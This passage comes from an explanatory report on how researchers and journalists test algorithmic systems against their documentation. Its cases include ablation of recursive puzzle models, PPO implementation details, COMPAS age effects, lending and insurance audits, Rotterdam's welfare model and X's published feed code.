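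Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, also tested this on the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a successor to HRM that replaces the two modules with one small network. TRM has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The researchers changed the inputs to a released version of the trained model. The standard procedure is to have the model solve 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, for example with the grid rotated or the colours swapped, and take the most common answer.

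| Identifier | Versions of each puzzle | Puzzles solved, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000, with a vote | 40.00% |
| Correct | 1, unaltered | 29.25% |
| Blank | 1,000, with a vote | 0% |
| Random, not the puzzle's own | 1,000, with a vote | 0% |

Voting added 10.75 points, and the identifier accounted for all 40 points of the score. These contributions add up to more than the total because voting can't help when every version gets the wrong answer. Replacing the identifier with a blank is more informative than replacing it with a wrong one. A wrong identifier could fail because it calls up another puzzle's rule, but the blank belongs to none of the 400 puzzles. Both replacements gave a score of zero, so the result doesn't depend on which one is used.

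Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier works like a key to a stored program for each puzzle, but stress that they did not examine the model's internals. They write that the identifiers used in evaluation do not overlap with those in training. This is hard to reconcile with their own result and with ARC Prize's account of HRM, because the model could hardly use an identifier it had never trained on to determine which rule to apply.

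The model needed few steps at test time, solving 38.25% of the puzzles after one step of its loop and 40.5% after the last. As with HRM, this does not show that the loop was unnecessary in training. Roye-Azar and colleagues limit all these findings to the one trained model they tested.

### Code details that explained PPO's success

Researchers had found a similar case of crediting the wrong component several years earlier in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Two popular training methods, TRPO and its successor PPO, are designed to keep the agent's behaviour from changing too much in one update. TRPO sets an explicit limit, while PPO uses a simpler technique called clipping, which removes the benefit of moving beyond a set range. Many researchers believed that clipping explained why PPO earned higher rewards than TRPO.

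In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared the standard PPO code with the paper that introduced the method. The code contained nine details that the paper left out or barely mentioned, such as rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate over time and setting the network's starting weights in a particular way. These details act during training, so the researchers had to retrain agents to test them.

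They first trained agents with every combination of four of the details, which makes 2⁴ = 16 versions. They used five random starting points for each version and searched for its best learning rate. The three details just mentioned each had a significant effect, and PPO needed all of them to reach its highest reward on the two simulated robots they tried.

They then trained agents with each method, with and without the details, to separate the effect of the details from that of the method. Each figure below is the average reward of at least 80 agents.

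| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without code details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Walker2d, standard PPO beat TRPO by 501 points. Without the implementation details, switching from TRPO to PPO lowered the reward by 56 points, which could be chance. With the details, the same switch raised it by 242. The Shapley value averages these two effects, attributing 93 of the 501 points to the method and 408 to the details. On Hopper, the method accounts for 73 points and the details for 397. On Humanoid, the figures are −68 and 288. The method's figure is negative because TRPO with the details did better than standard PPO.

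Engstrom and colleagues also trained agents with the details but without clipping. The average reward was 2,867 on Walker2d, 13% lower than standard PPO, and close to standard PPO on Hopper (2,371) and Humanoid (831). The comparison somewhat favours the version without clipping, because they searched for its best combination of details but kept PPO's standard ones. They also searched for the best combination for TRPO with details, and gave it an extra detail that PPO cannot use. The results are therefore stronger evidence that an agent can do well without clipping than of exactly how much clipping contributes.

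The nine details were in the public code, but reading it could not have shown that they mattered more than the method the paper was about.

### When other parts compensate

Removing one component can make it look less important than it is if another takes over. Suppose the invented lender goes back to its postcode list, which takes 8 points off, and adds a backup model that takes 6 points off if the list returns nothing for a risky area. While the list is running, it makes the entire deduction for an applicant in a listed postcode.

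| Intervention | Points from list | Points from backup | Total penalty | Effect on penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 8 | |
| Remove the list | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Remove the backup | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Remove the list, hold the backup at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Removing the list changes the penalty by only 2 points, although the list supplied all 8 points. The lender's two filters, described earlier, masked each other because both were already refusing the applicant, whereas here the backup starts to act only when the tester removes the list. Researchers who study language models call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. For instance, a later layer may make up for part of what the tester removed from an earlier one.

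Removing both components shows the full 8 points, but the tester has to know which components to remove together. In the last row of the table, she uses patching instead. She records what the backup does in a normal run, then removes the list while holding the backup at its recorded value, so that it can't respond. With a neural network, she can hold all the later parts at their recorded values without knowing which one would have compensated. The result is the component's direct contribution in normal operation. Ordinary removal, which leaves the backup free to act, still better predicts what would happen if the lender scrapped its list.

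HRM's behaviour on Sudoku fits this pattern. When Rodrigues and Kang zeroed the high-level state at the first of 16 steps, the share of correct cells fell by 6.8 points. Zeroing it at the last step, with no steps left to recover, lowered the share by 26.0 points. Zeroing it at all 16 steps lowered the share by only 19.3 points, perhaps because the low-level state then develops differently from the start. A tester can't estimate the effect of several removals by adding up the effects of single ones.

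### States the system never meets

Removal can also exaggerate a component's importance by putting the system in a state that never arises in normal use. In the earlier example, deletion set the rating to 0, a value no area had. A simple subtraction still works with such a value, but a neural network may not. Ren and Liu found that pushing HRM's internal state in an arbitrary direction typically made the state incoherent and the model unstable. To disturb its reasoning, they instead altered the puzzle in ways that kept its meaning, or used versions of the model saved at nearby points in training.

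A replacement value can do damage because it is unfamiliar to the system, and a tester can detect this by trying more than one replacement. On Sudoku, zeroing the low-level state of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model at every step did about as much damage as zeroing the high-level state. But when Rodrigues and Kang froze the low-level state at an earlier value, accuracy hardly changed. Freezing the high-level state near the start lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The damage from zeroing the low-level state may therefore come more from the unfamiliar value of zero than from the loss of any work the state does in later steps.

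In a version of HRM trained to find paths through mazes, which module had the larger effect depended on whether its state was zeroed or patched. Zeroing the high-level state at every step reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 points, while zeroing the low-level state reduced it by 8.5. But patching in the low-level state from another maze, at any step from the fourth on, reduced it by 43 to 56 points, while patching the high-level state had little effect until the final step. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the low-level state holds the path while the model works on it, and that the high-level state matters most when the model produces its answer. The results also depended on which output was measured. Zeroing barely changed the share of correctly labelled cells, because a path made useless by a single gap still has nearly all its cells labelled correctly.

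Averages and patched values have similar weaknesses. If a component only returns 0 or 8, its average might be 4, a value it never returns. A patched value comes from a real case but may not fit the case the tester copies it into, much like the impossible applicants that interventional replacement can create.

Weakening a component gradually is milder than removing it. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes a method that multiplies part of a language model's internal state by 1 − α, where α = 0 leaves it unchanged and α = 1 removes it. Applying this to the area model gives the applicant with an area rating of 16 a score of 58 + 16α. She reaches the pass mark of 60 at α = 1/8, so a slight weakening would get her the loan. Small changes keep the system closer to its normal states, and trying several values shows whether the output changes steadily or suddenly.

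A tester also needs to know how much damage any removal of the same size would do. Rodrigues and Kang trained simple models, called probes, to read information from HRM's internal states. With about 88% accuracy, the probes could tell whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule. But removing the directions the probes used affected HRM's answers no more than removing random directions. HRM's states contained the information, but there was no sign that HRM used it in the form the probes found.

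Another test split the model's state into thousands of features and removed the 50 most strongly active. In a version of HRM trained by a different method, this lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 29.64 percentage points. Removing 50 features chosen at random lowered it by 29.63 points, so the first result is not good evidence that the most active features in particular drive the model's answers.

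## Risk scores, loans, insurance and hiring: documents compared with behaviour

Companies that score defendants, borrowers or job applicants rarely let an outsider remove a component and rerun the system. Researchers studying the COMPAS risk score had only records of past cases, and testers of loans and car insurance had only the forms any customer fills in. Outsiders got access to the system itself in two cases, when journalists obtained a welfare-fraud model from the city of Rotterdam under freedom-of-information laws and when the hiring company pymetrics invited an audit.

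### COMPAS and the defendant's age

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, now also known as equivant, gives a formula for its violent recidivism score in a guide for practitioners. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reproduce it in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. With the weights numbered, it is

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

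The last three terms are subscales, each combining several questionnaire items. The company then converts the raw score to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores in the local population. The guide prints every weight as "w", so nobody can calculate a score from it. But the formula's treatment of age can still be tested, because it implies that an extra year lowers the raw score by the same amount at 20 as at 60.

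Rudin and colleagues could not submit invented defendants to COMPAS. They used ProPublica's records from Broward County, Florida, and added probation data from the county clerk. Together, these records covered only 11 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the violent score. A surrogate model like the one Tan and colleagues fitted to COMPAS could mislead, because its age curve would include the effect of any missing answers that vary with age.

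They avoided this problem by looking only at the lowest score at each age. If a defendant has just been arrested for the first time and has no points on any subscale, his age and his age at first arrest are the same. The formula then reduces to −(w₁ + w₂) × age, and nobody of his age can score lower. If the formula is right, the bottom edge of a plot of everyone's raw score against age will be a straight line. Missing answers don't affect this edge, since points on a subscale can only raise a score above it.

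The bottom edge turned out to be curved. Rudin and colleagues approximated it with four straight pieces.

| Age | Fall in the lowest violent score for each extra year |
|---|---|
| Up to 21.8 | 0.205 |
| 21.8 to 34.5 | 0.070 |
| 34.5 to 47.9 | 0.040 |
| Over 47.9 | 0.026 |

An extra year lowers the score of a 20-year-old about eight times as much as that of a 50-year-old. The effect of age on the general reoffending score varies less, from a drop of 0.056 a year among the youngest to 0.021 among the oldest. If this reconstruction is right, the guide correctly lists age as a factor but misdescribes how the score changes with it.

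The weak point is assuming that the records contain, at almost every age, someone with no points on any subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this for most of the criminal-history items, but they had no data on the 12 items about work and education. Young adults are less likely to have finished their education or found steady work. If every 19-year-old in the records had a few vocational points and some 40-year-olds had none, a formula that was linear in age would also produce a curved edge. Rudin and colleagues think this unlikely, because most items have only a few possible answers and the least risky answer is usually a common one. They also had only 92 people to fit the curve for the violence score.

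### Northpointe's reply, and what remains unproved

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe. They called the formula a "clearly informal description" in a guide for practitioners, and added that "discussions of appropriate variable transformations are beyond its scope". *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), a rejoinder by Rudin and colleagues, quotes this reply and reports that Jackson and Mendoza also described COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs.

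Northpointe does not say outright in the quoted passages that it transforms age. But if the score used age exactly as printed, the simplest reply would have been to say so, and Northpointe's mention of transformations makes the reconstruction considerably more believable. The reply is weaker as a defence of the guide. Rudin and colleagues object that the "informal description" is an equation, and a court official reading it would have no reason to suspect a missing step.

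Jackson and Mendoza, replying for the company, also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. The original article had concluded that criminal history seemed to have only a weak influence on the scores. When Rudin and colleagues recounted using arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the general score. The conclusion about criminal history therefore deserves less confidence than the one about age.

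The finding on race is also uncertain. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants received higher scores even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues object that ProPublica sorted defendants into three broad age groups, which fits badly among the young, where scores change fastest with age and Black defendants are overrepresented. After subtracting their own age curve from the violent score, they found that knowing race barely helped to predict the remainder. When they added race to boosted decision trees, a flexible kind of model, the typical error fell only from 0.452 to 0.443. They infer that race has at most a weak influence beyond age and criminal history. But their analysis shows only correlation, in records that lack many of the formula's inputs, so it cannot establish how the formula uses those inputs.

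(Their own account of ProPublica's work needed a correction too. In a preprint of the same title, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) had written that ProPublica's model was linear in age, although ProPublica had published its code.)

The documentation also omits the weight given to each factor. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) calculate that age alone can explain almost 60% of the variation in the violent score, much more than criminal history, gender or race. That share may include the effect of other inputs that vary with age. They argue that the missing weights matter in sentencing, where courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who sees "high risk" may read it as a judgment of the defendant's character when it mostly reflects the defendant's age.

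Northpointe's list of inputs has held up better than its formula. An earlier guide, Northpointe (2011), names the same five inputs to the violent score without giving an equation, and nothing in the reconstruction contradicts that list. When an article in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, the company, by then called equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of them measure a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues, who had used the same figure, accept in their rejoinder that the violent score depends on at most 26 inputs. But the 2011 guide is inconsistent about whether needs enter the risk score. Northpointe writes there that it does not use its needs scales to predict reoffending directly, yet it counts Vocation/Education as a needs scale and lists vocational and educational problems among the inputs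 to the violent score.

Without the formula, outsiders cannot tell how the company transforms the age variable or check an individual score. Rudin and colleagues found a person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, who had the lowest possible violence risk score. They suspect that someone entered the wrong data or left some out, but cannot confirm it. Jackson and Mendoza say that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring logic. If so, a court service could settle most of these questions, but a defendant could not.

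### Upstart and the applicant's college

Upstart, an online lender, said openly that it considered applicants' education. To measure how much this mattered, the Student Borrower Protection Center, a nonprofit, applied for dozens of loans as a 24-year-old financial analyst in New York earning $50,000 a year, changing only the college he had attended (KPBS, 2020). In *Educational Redlining* (2020), the center reported that he would pay nearly $3,499 more over a five-year loan as a graduate of Howard University, which is historically Black, than as a graduate of New York University.

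Upstart had already disclosed the factor, but applicants had no way of knowing its weight. The test measured the factor's effect in money.

A week later, as Banking Dive (2020) reported, five Democratic senators asked Upstart for proof that it tested its model for disproportionate harm to protected groups. Their inquiry found that Upstart considered the average standardised test score of each school's incoming students, according to a review on Senator Warren's office website. The lender may therefore have been responding to Howard's average score, in which case it would have treated graduates of any other school with the same average alike. In their review, the senators argue that this could still disadvantage minority borrowers, because minority students are concentrated in schools with lower average scores. Changing the college on an application could not have shown whether the model was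 responding to Howard itself or to its test scores. To find out, a tester would have to compare many schools with similar scores but different student bodies.

Upstart defended its model with results for its applicants as a whole. Under an agreement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it had reported that the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would, at average interest rates 16% lower. Those results do not rebut the test, because a model can lend to more people overall and still charge a Howard graduate more than an otherwise identical graduate of another university. The test was based on one fictional man, so it cannot show how Black applicants fared on average.

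Upstart agreed in December 2020 to a joint review of its lending outcomes, as the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund announced in *LDF and Student Borrower Protection Center Announce Fair Lending Testing Agreement* (2020). The law firm Relman Colfax carried out the review as independent monitor and could analyse real applications. It reported in 2021 that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. Its final report, in 2024, described an impasse with the company over whether a model with smaller disparities would be accurate enough to count as a workable alternative. The monitor's finding neither confirms nor refutes the $3,499 figure, because the monitor was examining outcomes for groups, and a gap in approval rates can arise even if college plays no part.

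### Birthplace and gender in Italian car insurance

For car insurance in Italy, the claim tested was that insurers comply with the law. EU law has barred insurers from setting individual premiums by gender since December 2012, and Italian and international rules also prohibit discrimination by origin. An insurer that sells policies under these rules is in effect claiming that neither factor raises the price.

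Fabris, Mishler and colleagues tested this in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021). According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), they entered about 2,000 invented driver profiles into a popular comparison website in 2020 and collected quotes from nine companies. The profiles varied in gender, birthplace, age, city of residence, vehicle, mileage and claims history, so the researchers could compare drivers who differed only in gender or birthplace, across many kinds of driver.

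Both factors changed the quotes directly. Birthplace did so more often, with higher quotes for people born abroad or in certain Italian cities. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos was quoted €1,000 more than one born in Milan with otherwise the same details. Accident rates where the driver lives cannot explain the difference, because city of residence was a separate entry on the form.

Testing insurers through a comparison website raises the same problem as testing Google's job ads, because the tester sees the output of several companies together. Fabris and colleagues dealt with this by requesting some of the quotes again on one insurer's own website. Gender and birthplace still changed the price there, so the comparison website was not the cause for that insurer. They also found that riskier drivers tended to see fewer quotes. A test that compared only prices would miss this, since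 an insurer that declines to quote gives no price.

*Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025) repeated the audit with more tests and more demographic factors, and again found that birthplace was the main source of discrimination. In Italy, 54% of people who took out car or motorbike insurance in 2022 consulted a comparison site.

Strong evidence shows that these insurers used birthplace, but it does not show why. They may have found that birthplace predicts claims. That would explain the practice but not make it lawful, and it would not help a customer who assumed that only her driving counted.

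### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help officials decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations, according to PS News (2023), and gave a risk score to each of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients. Some investigations were limited to documents such as bank statements, but Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, describes others that included home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Accenture, the consultancy that built the model, had promoted its approach as producing unbiased results.

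Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that officials had sent some of the key information by accident. With the model on their own computers, the journalists could change one entry in a recipient's profile and rerun the real calculation, which no outsider could do with COMPAS.

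Lighthouse Reports and WIRED concluded that the model discriminated by gender and ethnicity. Gender was an input, so changing it in the profile tests its effect directly. The evidence for ethnicity is indirect. The project page *Rotterdam Risk Score* points to language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. In this model, language skill was a proxy and also affected the scores. These findings contradict any claim that the results were unbiased, but they do not show that the city or Accenture meant to select people by ethnicity.

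The experiment measured effects on the score, which did not by itself determine who received a visit. Investigators looked at the recipients with the highest scores, and officials made the final choice.

The scores may also have predicted fraud poorly. Margaret Mitchell, who was lead author on the model card proposal, told the journalists that the model was essentially "random guessing" (Lighthouse Reports, 2023).

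Rotterdam had stopped using the model before the journalists published. According to WIRED's story, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed external auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of the data it used could bias its results. A recipient under investigation therefore did not know that there was a score to ask about, let alone which factors had produced it.

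### pymetrics: source code that matched the claim

The documentation was most accurate at pymetrics, which had job candidates play short computer games and compared their results with those of an employer's existing staff. The company claimed to test its models for adverse impact before employers used them, applying the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use.

In 2020, Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University compared pymetrics' source code with the company's claims. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) reports that the software did carry out the check as the company described. Reading the code is much better evidence for a claim about procedure than sending in invented candidates, which could have revealed a gap between men and women but would not easily have shown that the company applied the check routinely.

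The claim was narrow, because a tool can pass the four-fifths rule and still recommend 50 men for every 40 women when equal numbers of each apply. The audit did not examine whether the games identify people who will do the job well, so a tool that chose candidates at random could have passed the same check. The audit also could not cover what employers did with the recommendations.

There is also some reason for caution, because pymetrics paid for the audit and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. That does not make the finding wrong, and few companies would open their code on any other terms. But a company that expects to fail an audit has little reason to commission one, so commissioned audits probably give too favourable a picture of the industry.

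### What a scored person must be told

Most people who receive a score cannot run experiments on the system, so they depend on what the law requires others to tell them. In Wisconsin, a sentencing report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the court of the score's limitations. Part of that warning, as Rudin and colleagues quote the *Loomis* ruling, is that the company has invoked its proprietary rights to prevent disclosure of how it weighs the factors, which tells the defendant nothing about his own score.

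In the United States, a lender that refuses a borrower must give accurate reasons. Under the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on this subject in 2025, but these duties come from the statute and the regulation, so a lender still cannot use the complexity of its model to excuse a vague or false reason.

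The duty does not apply when an applicant accepts a loan on worse terms than requested, because the regulation does not count this as a refusal. The fictional Howard graduate in the Upstart test could therefore have paid $3,499 more without receiving a notice that mentioned his college.

European law gives people the right to ask how an automated decision was made. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of her credit score, as Malta's data protection regulator recounts in *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025). In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she must be able to understand which of her personal data the scoring firm had used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

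The court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. That would give her the outcome of an intervention on her own case. Take the invented lender's applicant who earns 60 thousand, has a debt ratio of 20% and lives in a listed postcode. She scores 56 and needs 60. The lender could truthfully give her any of these statements:

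| Change in her data | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises from 60 to 70 thousand | 60 | approve |
| Debt ratio falls from 20% to 12% | 60 | approve |
| Address moves to an unlisted postcode | 64 | approve |

Each statement is a prediction that she could check by applying again after the change, which makes it more useful to a tester than a list of factors. But a lender could give her correct advice about income and still conceal the postcode penalty. The court's remark on variations would not prevent this by itself, since it does not specify which variations to report. However, the lender would have to disclose its use of her postcode under the requirement to explain which data it used.

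In March 2026, the EU Court of Justice held that a company may refuse an access request made solely to claim compensation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access*. That should not affect people who want to know how a company scored them.

Trade secrecy is the more common obstacle. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that considers the explanation a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. A regulator or judge could therefore compare the real formula with the published account, even if the person who asked never sees the formula.

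## Platforms: published code and published explanations

Companies that score defendants or borrowers usually keep their formulas secret, but X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed. When X released the first version in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, said anyone would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the platform would probably show users. Other platforms publish explanations instead, such as a note beside an ad that gives a reason for showing it.

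Source code can prove what a program would do with given settings, models and data, but these are often missing from what a company publishes, and the company may run a different program. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) devised a way to read a platform's code that keeps track of what is missing, and applied it to the version of the code that X released in September 2025. Few audits examine source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which did so, and that one dealt with news apps.

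### Working backwards from the feed

X's 2025 release contains about 615,000 lines of code across dozens of services. Reading all of it would take too long and would still miss the many settings X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, a procedure they call a backwards walk.

They began by listing the parts that X had described as live or recently changed, in its help pages and its staff's posts. They used these statements only to decide where to look. They then started where the code assembles the timeline and followed the connections to each part on the list. In this step, the reachability check, they set aside any part that the pipeline serving the timeline never calls. They traced each remaining signal either to a source inside the release or to a dead-end, where the code depends on a model,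 service or value that the release does not contain.

They also sorted the components into four classes.

| Class | What a reader can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that converts an account's reputation to a scale of 0 to 100 |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | A factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, set to 0.75 unless X overrides it |
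| III, interface only | The request and the kind of answer, but not how a service produces it | Labels that Grok, X's language model, attaches to posts |
| IV, opaque | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

The reputation formula shows how much a reader can learn from a Class I component. It is

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank),

rounded and kept between 0 and 100, where PageRank measures an account's position in the network of who follows whom. Doubling an account's PageRank therefore adds 5.21 × ln 2, or about 3.6 points, before a later adjustment for accounts that follow many more people than follow them. Anyone can work this out without access to X. But the score reaches the 2025 feed only as an input to a ranking model outside the release, so nobody can work out what 3.6 points are worth.

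### One reply on its way to the feed

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes by tracing a single post. It is a reply by an author with a blue checkmark, which X sells as part of its Premium subscription, and the viewer doesn't follow that author.

A service called tweet-mixer finds the reply by merging about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Settings outside the code determine which sources run (Class II), and several sources query external indexes (Class III). The code then drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or something the viewer has already seen. The code contains these rules and their values (Class I). Other services attach the author's verification status, a score for how well the reply matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels (Class III).

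Next, an external model called Navi predicts the probabilities of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a reply (Class III). The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅.

The weights come from outside the code (Class II). The code then multiplies the score by two more factors, one because the viewer doesn't follow the author and one because the post is a reply. Both default to 0.75, so the post keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its score. Four more filters, if X has switched them on, remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the code combines the remaining posts with ads and about twenty other modules, inserted at fixed positions.

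A reader can therefore learn fairly specific details from the code, such as the 48-hour limit. The code only partly explains the larger question of why one reply outranks another, because it gives the form of the calculation but none of the numbers that go into it.

### Thirty weights set to zero

The released code contains 30 ranking weights, all set to 0.0 by default. If X used those values, every post would score zero and the scores could not rank anything. (An optional setting adds random noise by multiplying the weights, which would leave them at zero.) A reader can therefore tell from the code alone that X must use other values.

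The missing values matter because they determine which posts rank higher. X published some weights separately in 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists them as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and reports that the weights X published in August 2026 lowered the reply weight to 5.0. Suppose the model makes the following predictions for two posts, and only the reply weight changes.

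| | Chance of a reply | Chance of a repost | Chance of a like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 2% | 1% | 5% | 0.305 | 0.135 |
| Post B | 0.5% | 4% | 30% | 0.258 | 0.215 |

Post A, which provokes replies, ranks first under the old weight and second under the new one. The same code adds up the terms in both cases.

Li and Gao used the published code for an experiment that outsiders could not run on the live feed. They rebuilt the 2023 algorithm, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election, and simulated how posts from more and less credible sources would spread. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to others, and sometimes increased it. The gap shrank when they changed the form of the score so that a post got its full amplification only if the model predicted enough replies and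 quotes. In their simulation, the gap came from adding up all the predicted reactions, which lets many predicted likes make up for few predicted replies. Only X can currently test whether its own feed would respond the same way as this reconstruction with simulated users.

### What happened to the boost for paying authors

Twitter's March 2023 code multiplied a paying author's score by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for viewers who did not. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that a page Twitter wrote for users left out this boost to ordinary posts.

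The multipliers changed a post's score, and how that affected the number of people who saw the post depended on the scores of competing posts. Doubling a score from 0.20 to 0.40 moves a post past all its competitors if they score between 0.19 and 0.21. But if the top places go to posts that score above 1, even quadrupling the score to 0.80 doesn't move the post into any of those places.

The 2025 release no longer contains the multipliers. Verification status is now one of the inputs to Navi, a model that isn't in the release, so Bekavac and Mayer can't determine how much verification counts or even whether it raises or lowers a score. Verification also has less direct effects. The reputation calculation gives verified accounts the highest possible starting weight, and the push-notification service still calls a 2023 component that by default places paying authors' posts ahead of all others.

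Data on the reach of posts can't fill the gap. NerdTechy's *The data is in — here's what paying for X actually gets you* (2026) reports an analysis by Buffer, a company that sells social media tools, of 18.8 million posts from 71,000 accounts between August 2024 and August 2025. Premium accounts had about ten times the reach per post of ordinary ones. But paying users probably have more followers and put more effort into their posts, so the comparison has the same flaw as the journalist's records of the invented lender.

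The "verified" label has also covered different groups of accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2026) studied Twitter before it became X and found that accounts verified under the older system, such as businesses and government officials, got less exposure in the algorithmic feed than unverified accounts or those that paid for verification. An average over all accounts with a checkmark would have mixed the older group with the paying one.

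### Code that no longer runs

The 2025 update rebuilt the feed around a single pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. The current feed doesn't call any of these leftover files. They refer to 36 parameters that the release doesn't define, and these parameters look like dead-ends because the code needs values that are missing. Bekavac and Mayer found all 36, with their default values, in the July 2023 version.

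The 36 mechanisms include 17 engagement weights, filters against "competitor" accounts and links, and a setting that let verified authors reach a stranger without a like or follow from anyone in that person's network. The 2025 release is no evidence that X suppresses its rivals, though someone who searched the code for "competitor" could easily announce that it does. Bekavac and Mayer admit that they would have reported mechanisms of this kind themselves without the reachability check.

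NerdTechy's article shows how such errors spread. It gives the multipliers of 4 and 2 as the current reason for Premium accounts' tenfold reach, although X had published code without them months earlier.

The check covers only the pipelines registered in the release, and X may deploy others. It can therefore show that the published feed doesn't use a piece of code, but not that X doesn't use it.

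### The 13 dead-ends

After setting aside the unreachable code, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 dead-ends. They fall into four rough groups.

| Group | What is missing | What an auditor can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The Navi model; an alternative model called Phoenix; the service that scores a match with the viewer's interests; the data and settings behind the reputation score; the values of the 30 weights | How much each input counts, and which kinds of engagement X rewards |
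| Grok's labels | The prompts and model; the definitions of the labels; the identifiers of the topic categories | What makes a post "spam" or "low quality" |
| Lists kept elsewhere | The source of the evergreen table; the contents of the evergreen video index; the source of the non-Blue verification flags | Who gets special treatment, and by what criteria |
| Running system | The entire product behind a video carousel; the on/off switches for Grok, Phoenix, the evergreen channels and logging | Which parts run at all |

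Bekavac and Mayer expected some of these gaps. Platforms treat ranking weights as trade secrets, and spammers could evade a spam filter if they knew its exact thresholds. But outsiders can't tell whether either reason justifies a particular gap.

The labels are the hardest gap to close. In 2023, conventional classifiers made the decisions about abusive posts, and X published their design and the names of the labels. Grok now supplies some of those judgments, and the release contains neither its prompts nor its definitions. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of a "safety blocklist" of web addresses that included nytimes.com and bbc.com, which appeared in files that someone posted from Meta's AI agent, Muse. Releasing Grok's prompts and weights would help, but a language model can give different answers when run twice on the same post. X's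 pipeline stores one label per post and reuses it, so an auditor would also need the stored labels.

The audit found one statement in the code to be accurate, at least for the released code. Grok can label a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral, and according to a comment beside that label, it is "used only for metrics tracking" and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer looked for any filter, scoring factor or model input that used the label and found none. They also found that the system can count how many posts of each inclination it serves and log the totals with the viewer's user ID, although this is off by default. The released code does not show whether an unreleased service reads those counts.

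### What X added in 2026

All of this applies to the 2025 release. In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a new repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Musk had promised new versions every four weeks, with notes on what had changed.

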